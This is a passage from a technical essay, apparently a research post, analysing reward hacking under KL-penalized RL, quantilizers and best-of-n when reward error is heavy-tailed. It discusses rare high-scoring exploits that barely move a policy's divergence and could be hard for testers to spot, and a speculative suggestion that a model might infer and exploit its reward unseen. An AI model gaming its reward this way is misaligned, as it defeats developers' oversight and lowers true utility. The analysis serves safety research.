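Keeping β fixed at 0.1 is fairly safe in this example, but holding the divergence at 10 nats would require lowering β to about 0.048, which gives the catastrophic action a probability of 52%.

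This analysis describes the optimum, which training may never find. A learner that learns only from actions it has sampled would need about a billion samples to see the catastrophic action once. Training is more likely to reach the optimum if it can raise that action's probability in stages, by first reinforcing related actions that are more common and also score well.

### When the effective penalty is weaker than it looks

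The cap depends on R and β as the training method actually uses them, and several common choices change one or the other.

Some methods reward a model if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so that training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. Matrenok and colleagues show that the optimum is the usual one with β replaced by

β/(k(1 − x)^(k−1)),

where x is the success probability after training. While success is rare, this is close to β/k. For problems with correct answers, that is the purpose of the method. If the only "success" is a one-in-a-billion exploit of the score, then at β = 0.1 and k = 4 the same formula raises it to 21%, compared with 2 in 100,000 for k = 1.

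GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses. If only one response in a thousand receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so dividing by it raises R from 1 to about 32. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that when GRPO with a KL penalty converges, its success probability is higher than the reference model's.

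R also grows with the number of rewarded steps. According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the environment is deterministic, the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of a whole trajectory by the exponential of its total reward divided by β. If an agent can earn up to 1 at each of 100 steps, R is 100, and keeping the cap at 22,000 requires β = 10.

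The penalty may also not be the intended one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined how open-source projects implement it. One method differentiates a simple estimate of the divergence, which gives a gradient that averages zero and so applies no penalty at all. A more common method penalizes KL(P0‖P), with the two distributions swapped. For a single decision, the swapped penalty leads to the density ratio

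P(a)/P0(a) = β/(λ − U(a)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The cap of exp(R/β) does not hold for this rule. If only the catastrophe scores 1, the rule at β = 0.1 takes it about 90% of the time. The swapped divergence averages over the base's actions, and the base almost never takes this one, so raising its probability adds little to the penalty. Tang and Munos trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the correct and swapped penalties gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They suggest this is because the model stayed close to its base. Comparing averages would also be unlikely to reveal a difference in how often the model does something very rare.

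### Per token, per response and over a deployment

How much a budget of 10 nats allows depends on how much text it covers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that when the divergence between two versions of a model during training is capped at each token, the bound on the total still grows in proportion to length.

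The average also doesn't show which tokens diverge. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which studies token-level changes from reinforcement learning, describes a base model and its tuned version as typically close. But 999 unchanged tokens and one with a divergence of 10 nats also average 0.01 nats per token, and a single token can determine whether an agent runs a destructive command.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, observed KL divergence concentrated in this way. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation, with a reward for positive-sounding replies from the student and a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, or 0.08 per token, the model diverged sharply from the base model early on to switch to saying nothing, then stayed silent with little further divergence. Lengthening the conversation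 without raising the budget made empty replies more frequent at 20 nats and left them about equally frequent at 10 nats. In both cases the divergence per token fell, but the behaviour did not move back towards the base model. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers think in terms of total divergence.

The divergence per response is usually also an average over prompts. Suppose a model takes the one-in-a-billion action with certainty on 1% of prompts and copies the base model on the rest. Its divergence is 20.7 nats on that 1% but 0.21 nats on average. A budget below 20.7 nats would rule this out if it applied to each prompt separately, as in the version of RLHF that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

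Even a tiny KL budget per response may be too large over a whole deployment. A limit of 6 millionths of a nat keeps the probability of the catastrophic action to about one in a million per response. Over a million independent responses, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%, compared with 0.1% for the base model. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a budget of 0.014 nats for the entire deployment, or 14 billionths of a nat per response if divided equally.

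### KL values in recent training

Recent measurements are far above these levels. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares how much language models forget after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. It reports how far two small models diverged from their initial versions when trained separately on each of three tasks.

| Model and method | Following instructions | Knowledge questions | Arithmetic puzzles |
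|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 2.6 | 4.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, supervised | 61.1 | 48.4 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 | 0.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, supervised | 47.8 | 9.2 | 846.6 |

We cannot compare these figures directly with a KL budget, because they measure the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(P0‖P). If that divergence is D, a rare action's new probability can be as high as about 1 − e^(−D), however small its original probability p is. If the figures are in nats per response, even the lowest, 0.4, would allow a response's probability to rise from one in a billion to 33%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the measured divergence does not rule it out.

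The penalties in use are also too weak for the exp(R/β) cap to be very reassuring. The GRPO runs used a coefficient of 0.05, which gives a cap of about 490 million for a reward between 0 and 1, before any rescaling by the standard deviation. Tang and Munos used β = 0.001 in their comparison on mathematics problems, which gives a cap of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model than it has to. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with the lowest KL divergence from the original model, and that models forget less when they stay closer to the original. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was a more moderate 0.52. This tendency helps preserve a model's ordinary abilities, but it offers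 little protection when the catastrophic action is the way to get a high score. The lowest-divergence solution then takes that action as often as the score requires and copies the base model the rest of the time.

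## KL-penalized training with heavy-tailed reward error

In the one-in-a-billion examples, the score had a limited range, so optimization with a tiny KL budget could raise the average score only slightly. A heavy-tailed error removes that limit. Kwa and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) proved that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, with no gain in true utility.

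### Moving a little probability a long way

By Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target M and any tolerance ε, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy using a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. It multiplies the probabilities of all scores above t by the same factor, raising their total to c/t, and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. Since each of these scores is at least t, together they contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average, however large t is.

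The cost comes from the earlier formula for raising the probability of one event, where the event is now "a score above t". The construction leaves the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged, so the divergence is exactly d(c/t‖F̄(t)). For large t this is close to

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/F̄(t)].

As t grows, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. For a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) eventually falls below a·t for every a > 0. The KL divergence is then below (c/t) · at = ac, and because a can be as small as we like, it tends to zero.

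For the power law with tail probability t⁻³ and c = 10, the construction raises the mean by about 15 at any large threshold t, because scores above t average 1.5t. At t = 1,000, the optimizer gives these scores a probability of 1% instead of one in a billion, for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them a probability of one in 100,000, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The table compares this with the other tails from the first section. The mean rises by between 10 and 15 in every cell.

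| Threshold t | New probability above t | Cost in nats: power law | Stretched exponential | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 0.67 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 5 million |

With an exponential tail, −log F̄(t) equals t, so the KL divergence tends to c, or 10 nats. With a normal tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain increases with t.

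The mean can grow without limit if c increases slowly with t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by giving scores above t a probability of 1/t^0.8. For the power law above, this raises the mean by 24 at t = 10⁶ and by 377 at t = 10¹², while the KL divergence falls from 0.0005 nats to 15 billionths of a nat.

### From scores to text

RLHF penalizes the divergence between two language models, whereas the earlier result concerns the divergence between two distributions of scores. Theorem 3 extends that result to any system in which each action has a deterministic outcome and the score depends only on the final state. Text generation is such a system, since each token is added to the text so far and the reward model scores the finished response.

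The first step applies the same construction to whole responses, multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same for responses as for scores.

The second step turns the new distribution into a model that writes one token at a time. The model samples each token from the new distribution's conditional probabilities given the text so far, which reproduces that distribution exactly. The divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence of the whole response, so they are small too.

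For example, suppose the base model has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of scoring above a million, all of it from one six-token response, and gives each token in that response a probability of one in 1,000. The new model writes this response once in 100,000 times. To do so, it raises the probability of the first token only from 0.1% to 0.101%, the second to 1.1%, the third to 91% and the rest to nearly 100%. Almost all of the change comes after openings that the model hardly ever writes. Testers would have to sample about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

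The theorem requires actions to have deterministic results, so it applies only to extreme scores that the policy can bring about through its own choices. This limit matters for agents that act in the world, where returns may be heavy-tailed because of luck. In gambling, for example, a policy can choose to bet but cannot choose to win the jackpot.

### What happens to true utility

By Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed under the base distribution, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average of V, and any gain in V disappears as the divergence goes to zero.

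Dymetman's identity gives a short proof. Let K be the divergence, and let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the base's average of exp(λ(V − mean V)). For every λ > 0,

E_P[V] − E_P0[V] ≤ (K + ψ(λ))/λ.

A light tail makes ψ(λ) finite for some small λ, which is enough for the proof. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives a bound of √(2σ²K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound for every score whose ψ is no larger than a normal distribution's. Mroueh notes that the limit depends on the score's tail under the base model, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

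By Corollary 1, when true utility is light-tailed and error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed, there are policies whose divergence tends to zero and whose average score tends to infinity, while their average utility tends to a value no higher than the base's. For example, suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1 and X follows the power law. The policy with t = 1,000,000 raises the average score by about 15, but its divergence of 0.0003 nats limits any gain in average utility to at most 0.024.

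The corollary does not assume that X and V are independent, and it sets no lower limit on utility, because the definition of a light tail concerns only large positive values. Suppose that each response with a very large error also does harm equal to half of that error, so that V = −X/2. The same policy then raises the average score by 7.5 and lowers average utility by 7.5, still at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Increasing c can make the harm arbitrarily large. The stock-market agent that profits from a crash would be an example if the possible crashes had no practical limit on their size.

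### If true utility is heavy-tailed too

In online discussion of the theorem, a reader objected that utility may be just as heavy-tailed as error, in which case almost nothing follows from the theorem. The respondent conceded much of this, because a KL penalty hardly restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity. Utility and error could both go to infinity, either could alone, or utility could even go to minus infinity. Predicting the outcome then requires an assumption about how utility and error are related.

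If utility and error are independent, the heavier tail dominates. If both followed the power law, each would contribute about 7.5 of the 15 points. But if the tail of utility V falls like t⁻⁴ instead of t⁻³, only about one in 1,000 of the scores above 1,000 comes from high utility. So a modest difference between the tails is enough to restore the pessimistic result.

The reply gave two reasons to expect error to have the heavier tail. First, proxies often stop tracking their goals, and most human institutions that use them work only because people notice and correct the failures. Second, systems that exploit a faulty reward often reach extremely high values. The reply allowed that a continually updated reward model as capable as the policy might behave differently. These reasons justify suspicion about errors in general but do not establish the tail of any particular reward.

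### Light-tailed error and a missing assumption

Theorem 4 is the optimistic counterpart. As printed, it assumes that X and V are both light-tailed, that V has no upper limit and that U has a continuous distribution. It concludes that average utility under the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

The theorem's printed statement leaves out the assumption that X and V are independent. The heading above the theorem includes it, and Kwa and colleagues say later in the paper that the theorem requires it. The proof is also circular, because its last line uses the infinite limit it is supposed to prove.

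With independence, there is a simpler argument. The optimum multiplies base probabilities by exp(U/β), and since U = V + X, this factor splits in two. The base distribution splits in the same way, so

P(v, x) is proportional to [P0(v) exp(v/β)] · [P0(x) exp(x/β)].

The first bracket contains only v, so true utility has the same distribution as it would if the optimizer had used V as the score at the same β. As β falls, this distribution puts more weight on high values of V, and its mean grows without limit if V has no upper bound.

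Some of the divergence still goes to raising error instead of utility. Suppose V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, utility rises by 2 and error by 8, for a total divergence of 10 nats. With no error, the same divergence would have raised utility by 4.5.

### Exponential tails

The theorem assumes that an optimum exists, in addition to independence. The formula for the optimum holds only if Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the base distribution, is finite. Heavy-tailed scores make Z infinite for every β. Exponential tails count as light, but they also make Z infinite when β is small.

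Let the error X be exponential with F̄(x) = e^(−x), and let the utility V be independent of X and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For β above 1, the mean error at the optimum is β/(β − 1) and the mean utility is 1/β.

| β | Average error | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 0.99 |
| 1 or less | no optimum | no optimum |

At β = 1 or below, there is always another policy with a higher penalized score. One way to see this is to replace the distribution of X with an exponential distribution of mean m. This changes the penalized score by

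(1 − β)(m − 1) + β log m,

which grows without limit as m increases whenever β is at most 1.

Theorem 4 therefore requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. Kwa and colleagues make this stronger assumption about error in their companion result on selecting scores above a threshold, but not in Theorem 4. Without this assumption, utility in the example never rises by more than one standard deviation before the optimum disappears. Mroueh defines a wider class, sub-gamma distributions, for which a bound on ψ(λ) is guaranteed only when λ is below some cut-off. The exponential distribution is in this class, with a cut-off here of λ = 1, or β = 1.

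A KL budget would still work in this example, since with 10 nats no policy could raise average error by more than 12.6. For exponential tails, a fixed divergence is safer than a small fixed β, though a fixed β was safer for bounded scores.

### When error depends on utility

Light tails offer much less protection if the size of the error depends on the quality of the response, even if the score is correct on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Utility and error both have light tails, but as β shrinks, the optimum's average utility tends to 1 instead of infinity. The highest scores come from ordinary responses with large errors, because the errors have a wider spread than utility.

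The outcome is worse if the score is instead noisy only for poor responses, with V between −3 and −2, and the errors there have the same variance of 4.

| β | Average utility with an accurate score | Average utility with noisy scores for poor responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | −1.9 |
| Limit as β shrinks to 0 | infinite | −2 |

As β decreases, utility at first rises almost as it would with an accurate score, then falls well below the base's average. A designer who stopped at β = 0.5 would have little warning of the fall at β = 0.33.

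Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions without a KL penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure too hard is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and finds that the relation between them matters too. In one of its cases, large errors mostly accompany small values of the goal, so optimizing the measure drives the goal to zero. In that case, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what tail weight alone would suggest.

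Dependence may also explain why training hard against a reward model eventually lowered true performance in earlier experiments, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared mostly light-tailed. They suggest that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF so far.

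### When one overrated response takes over

A model with a length limit has only finitely many responses, so an optimum always exists. We can then ask when a single overrated response dominates it. Let the response a have base probability p and score u. Let W be the highest penalized score, E[U] − β·KL(P‖P0), that a policy can reach without ever producing a. By the formula for the optimum,

W = β log Σ P0(b) exp(U(b)/β),

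where the sum covers every response b other than a. A policy that always produces a has a divergence of log(1/p), so its penalized score is u − β log(1/p). Under the optimum, the odds of producing a are

P(a)/(1 − P(a)) = exp([u − β log(1/p) − W]/β).

The response therefore takes up more than half of the optimum exactly when

u > W + β log(1/p).

The change is abrupt when β is small, because increasing u by 9.2β raises the response's probability from 1% to 99%.

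For the visitor choosing a restaurant at β = 1, W is 3.6. The shellfish stall, which gets one in 10,000 resident visits, would need a rating of 12.8 to take over the visitor's choices, so the five-point scale prevents it. But if a software fault gave the stall a rating of 5,000, it would take over at any β below about 540. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also make the visitor copy the residents' choices among the other restaurants.

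A response that is ten times rarer needs a score only 2.3β higher. Whether rarer responses reach such scores depends on how heavy the tail is. If scores have an exponential tail, the score that the base exceeds with probability p is log(1/p), which exceeds β log(1/p) only when β is below 1. With the power law, that score is p^(−1/3), which exceeds β log(1/p) for every β once p is small enough. At β = 100, this happens at a score of about 2,300, which the base exceeds about 8 times in 100 billion. If scores were capped at 1,000, the same β would prevent a takeover.

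Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study the case in which many bad responses share the same flaw. In their model, good responses have a score of 0. Bad ones have a score of γ but a true value of −1, and the base produces them with total probability ε. Translated into the notation used here, the bad responses take over when

β < γ/log((1 − ε)/ε).

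This is the takeover condition with the total probability of all the bad responses in place of p. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is β = 0.145. At β = 0.1, 96% of the optimized model's responses are bad. The score would still look accurate when checked on the base model, because its mean squared error there is only 0.004.

Labelling more samples from the base helps little. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad responses and that each human label corrects the score of only the response it applies to. After a million labels, about 370 of the bad responses would still have uncorrected scores, and the optimum at β = 0.1 would produce one of them 89% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose instead labelling responses that an optimized model might plausibly favour. In their model, about 23,000 such labels correct the scores of every bad response with 99% probability. A real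 reward model would generalize from its labels, so it might need far fewer in either case, but it could also generalize wrongly.

### Whether training finds such policies

Corollary 1 shows that bad policies exist near the base but, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, not that training leads to them. They describe the low-divergence policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think the score and the divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which might allow utility to rise as well.

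The small divergence in the corollary is possible, but an ordinary KL penalty does not favour it. In the power-law example with t = 1,000 and β = 1, moving 1% of the probability above the threshold raises the expected score by about 15 points and the divergence by 0.15 nats. Moving all of it raises the score by about 1,500 points and the divergence by 20.7 nats. The penalized score is about 100 times higher in the second case, so maximizing it leads well past 1%. At a large divergence, Theorem 2 no longer guarantees that utility stays near the base's level, so the outcome depends on the actual utility of the high-scoring responses.

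Kwa and colleagues consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely under two other training objectives. In one, the benefit from the average score levels off. Suppose the objective is the logistic function of E[U], which levels off at 1, minus the KL divergence. If the base's average score is 0, its value is 0.5. Raising a normally distributed V with a standard deviation of 1 achieves at most 0.53, because the divergence soon outweighs the extra benefit. The exploit with t = 1,000,000 achieves 0.9997. Once the benefit has nearly levelled off, the objective can only be improved by reducing the divergence, so all near-optimal policies have utility close to the base's. The construction works only if the function is applied to the average, because applying it to each response's score would bound the scores themselves.

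The other objective holds the divergence at a fixed target. Kwa and colleagues use a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how severe each exploit is. They argue that when the average score is already large, giving up quality to leave more of the divergence for exploits raises the score more than making the exploits less frequent.

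A calculation with a KL budget of 1 nat supports this. Suppose that quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the KL divergence from raising quality and the KL divergence from exploitation simply add. Without exploits, the best policy uses the whole budget to raise quality by 1.4. If it can also produce errors above 1,000 from the power-law tail, it does so about 6% of the time and raises quality by only 0.012. With errors above a million, it raises quality by 0.00003. This is the best policy within the budget, so the result does not depend on training going wrong, but training does have to discover the exploits.

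The main practical objection, raised by a reader in online discussion, is that reinforcement learning has to sample an extreme reward before it can reinforce it, so developers could notice the outlier. The objection holds at the start of training, when the highest score among 10 million samples from the power law is typically about 240. A score of a million would almost never appear, and even 240 would stand out clearly against the average of 1.5. The authors changed a claim that such policies might be "impossible" to detect by observation to say "difficult". They remained concerned about future training methods that optimize better or are harder for people to inspect. A reader also suggested, as a much more speculative possibility, that a model could work out its reward function and carry out an exploit it had never tried in training.

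Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and a KL penalty with β = 1. A small reward model supplied the scores, and a stronger one, not used in training, stood in for true utility. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly exaggerates the extremes. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1, while a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

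Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, with the model tested on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps. With heavy-tailed scores, the training score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its base, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. The gap between the two was much clearer than with the original scores. Adding random heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead gave a similar pattern.

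Ordinary training can therefore find policies that raise a heavy-tailed proxy and lower a better measure of quality, despite a KL penalty. But the collapse happened as the divergence grew, not at the vanishing divergence of Corollary 1. This result fits Kwa and colleagues' expectation that the score and the divergence would rise together, but not their hope that utility might rise too. The tails were also artificial, and the stand-in for true utility was a reward model with its own errors.

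Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to attack a reward model without adding artificial tails. They passed the model's token IDs directly to the reward model and left out the prompt, so nonsense could score well. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score again rose with the divergence, while a separate reward model's score rose at first and then fell. Exploits were unusually easy to find in this set-up, so the result is little evidence of how often they would arise in ordinary training.

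## Picking the top-scoring samples with heavy-tailed error

Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so a single enormous score cannot dominate the selection as it can under a KL penalty. Heavy-tailed error still undermines the selection because outputs with large errors are overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

### Raising the threshold

A quantilizer samples from the outputs that score above a threshold t, and shrinking q raises t. Kwa and colleagues study the average utility of these outputs, E[V | X + V ≥ t], as t grows.

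The table shows this average when utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of utility with the power-law tail x⁻³ used earlier. The last column keeps the same share of outputs but uses a normal error with the same standard deviation, 0.87.

| Score threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average utility, power-law error | Average utility, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
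| 2 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.11 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 3.7 |

If the error follows a power law, a designer who lowered q from about 10% to 0.1% would lose three quarters of the gain in utility and raise the 1/q bound on hidden cost a hundredfold.

Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the average falls all the way back to the base's. Utility and error must be independent, and utility must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which means that the chance of two draws adding up to more than x approaches twice the chance of one draw exceeding x. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Finally, the tail of utility must be lighter than the tail of error by more than a factor of t. In symbols, for some p > 1,

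tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0.

The proof divides the selected outputs into four groups by their utility:

- If utility is very low, the error must exceed t by a wide margin to compensate, so these outputs are rare.
- If utility is ordinary, the error must be close to t. At a threshold of 100, an output with V = 1 needs an error above 99 and an output with V = 0 needs one above 100. The first is only 3% more likely, so selection barely favours the better output.
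- If utility and error are both large but neither is close to t, two unlikely things must happen together. For heavy tails, one extreme value is the more likely explanation.
- If utility is close to t or above it, the lighter tail of utility makes these outputs much rarer than those with an error of that size.

So nearly all the selected outputs are in the second group, where utility is distributed almost as it is under the base. With standard normal error, an error above 99 would be about 10⁴³ times more likely than one above 100, so selection would very strongly favour the better output.

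The factor of t matters because rare outputs with enormous utility can raise the average. Suppose the error has the tail t⁻³ and utility has the tail t⁻⁴ for t above 1. Nearly all high scores then come from large errors, but the few that come from high utility raise the average utility of the selected samples, which approaches twice the base distribution's average as selection gets stricter. If utility had the tail t⁻³·⁵, the average would grow without limit.

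### Errors light enough for selection to keep working

Theorem 6 covers independent errors whose tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero. If utility has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average utility of the selected outputs then grows without limit.

For any level c, the proof compares the selected outputs below c with those above c + 1. To be selected, an output in the lower group needs an error at least one point larger than an output in the upper group does. As t rises, that extra point becomes arbitrarily unlikely, so almost none of the selected outputs remain below c, however high c is.

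Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. An extra point of error is e times less likely at any threshold, so raising the threshold eventually stops increasing average utility. For normal utility with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with the tail e^(−x), average utility levels off at 1, the same limit it approached under a KL penalty before the optimum disappeared.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put the three cases into one formula for utility with an upper limit. Let λ be the limiting slope of −log P(X > t). As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected outputs tends to

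E[V·exp(λV)]/E[exp(λV)],

where both averages are under the base. A normal error has λ = ∞, and the limit is the highest possible utility. A heavy-tailed error has λ = 0, which gives the base's average. For exponential errors the limit lies in between. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer is worth one point and λ = 1. Selection can then raise the share of correct answers to 73% but no further.

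Best-of-n has the same limits, because its winner is a random draw from everything that scores above the runner-up. On average, a fraction 2/(n + 1) of the base probability lies above the runner-up, so increasing n works like shrinking q.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. Utility had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 whenever that was finite. With normal error, utility rose steadily as n grew. In five of six combinations of a utility distribution with heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t error, utility peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then fell. In the sixth, where both utility and error had power-law tails, the peak came near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, utility never rose noticeably.

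A heavy tail may have no visible effect at practical values of n. Gui and colleagues ran similar simulations with n up to 512 and Student-t errors, whose tails fall like t to the power −ν. For ν of 6 or less, utility always started to fall within that range. For ν = 30 it never did, although in theory it must eventually return to the base's average.

### Weak, strong and infinite versions of Goodhart's law

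El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether a measure still tracks the goal among the outputs it ranks highest. They calculate the correlation between score and utility within the top fraction α of outputs. Under the weak version of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero and further optimization is useless. Under the strong version, it becomes negative and further optimization does harm. Under the infinite version, average utility falls without limit. They assume that error and utility are independent except in the infinite version.

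When errors are exponentially distributed and utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches exactly zero at a certain threshold and stays there. If the errors average 0.1, this happens when the designer keeps the top 10% of samples, and the average utility of the selected samples stays at 0.90 even if the designer keeps a smaller fraction.

When error and utility are both normal, the correlation between score and utility falls towards zero very slowly as α shrinks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the score reliable as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of utility. For a correlation of 0.99 over the whole base distribution, this threshold is about the top 1 in 50 billion samples. Average utility continues to rise even when the correlation is near zero.

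When the error follows a power law and utility is spread between 0 and 1, raising the selection threshold first increases the average utility of the selected outputs, then returns it to the base average. The correlation between score and utility among these outputs turns negative and can reach about −0.5. Outputs with lower utility need a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that exceeds a higher mark tends to exceed it by more. For example, if the probability of an error above x is x⁻³ and the threshold is 10, selected outputs with zero utility score 15 on average, while those with a utility of 1 score 14.5. The highest scores therefore come disproportionately from the worse outputs.

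If utility and error both have power-law tails, the correlation among the top outputs tends to 1 when utility has the heavier tail and turns negative when error does. The negative correlation may take extreme selection to appear. In one example, the strong effect appeared only around the top 1 in 4 million. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

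El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results for lognormal errors show utility rising, falling and then rising again, but they warn that these computations may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it cannot last, because by Gui and colleagues' formula, a bounded utility must return to the base's average.

From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between score and utility over the whole base, selecting a fraction smaller than

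α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. They give these values:

| Correlation ρ | Smallest safe fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about the top 49% |
| 0.99 | the top 14% |
| 0.99995 | the top 1% |

The rule is a useful warning that a high correlation does not justify extreme selection, but its figures are too strict. Its derivation uses a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the correct variance is 1/12. For a correlation of 0.99, a direct calculation with the correct variance and an x⁻³ tail gives a best fraction of about 4%, instead of 14%. The rule is too strict by an even wider margin for goals without an upper limit. In the table of thresholds above, where the correlation is 0.76, the rule gives a minimum of 87% of outputs to keep, but average utility with power-law error continues to rise until only roughly the top 9% are kept.

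### When the error depends on utility

Even if a score is correct on average at every level of utility, its error may not be independent of utility, and Theorem 6 needs that independence. In Kwa and colleagues' example, errors are normal and occur only where V is between −1 and 1. Average utility approaches 1 as the threshold rises, the same limit as under a shrinking KL penalty, because among the outputs with errors, those with V near 1 need the least error to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but either value contradicts the unlimited growth that Theorem 6 would give under independence.

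Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normally distributed errors whose standard deviation varies smoothly with a bounded utility. As the threshold rises, the selected outputs concentrate at the level of utility where that standard deviation is largest. Strong selection therefore picks bad outputs if the score is noisiest for them.

In tests with utility distributed uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73, best-of-n kept improving up to n = 512 in all six settings when the spread of the errors increased with utility. When the spread decreased with utility, utility began to fall as n grew in four of the six settings, and the largest fall left best-of-n worse than a random choice. In one setting where utility fell, the score still ordered pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

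El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite version of Goodhart's law also relies on the error depending on utility. In their example, utility has no lower limit, and the error has a power-law tail that gets slightly heavier as utility falls. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility, so a designer who checked only those two statistics would see no warning. As selection tightens, average utility goes to minus infinity.

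Dependence doesn't always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider utility and error that are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Above a high threshold m, average utility is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The paper assumes that a is greater than b, which makes this positive, so utility grows without limit. It calls the case benign because the correlation among the selected outputs still goes to zero. The formula shows that a + c > 0 is enough for utility to grow without limit, which means only that score and utility are positively correlated before selection. For jointly normal variables, a designer can therefore use the ordinary correlation to tell whether strong selection will help.

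In their second example, average utility falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Utility is exponential with a mean of 1, and outputs with low utility tend to have large errors. Outputs scoring above a high threshold m have an average utility of approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets how fast the error's tail falls. The share of outputs above m is also approximately (η/m)^(b−1), so selecting the top 1% leaves an average utility of about 0.01 for any b. A lighter tail makes utility fall faster only because the same threshold keeps fewer outputs.

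### How far best-of-n can raise a rare action

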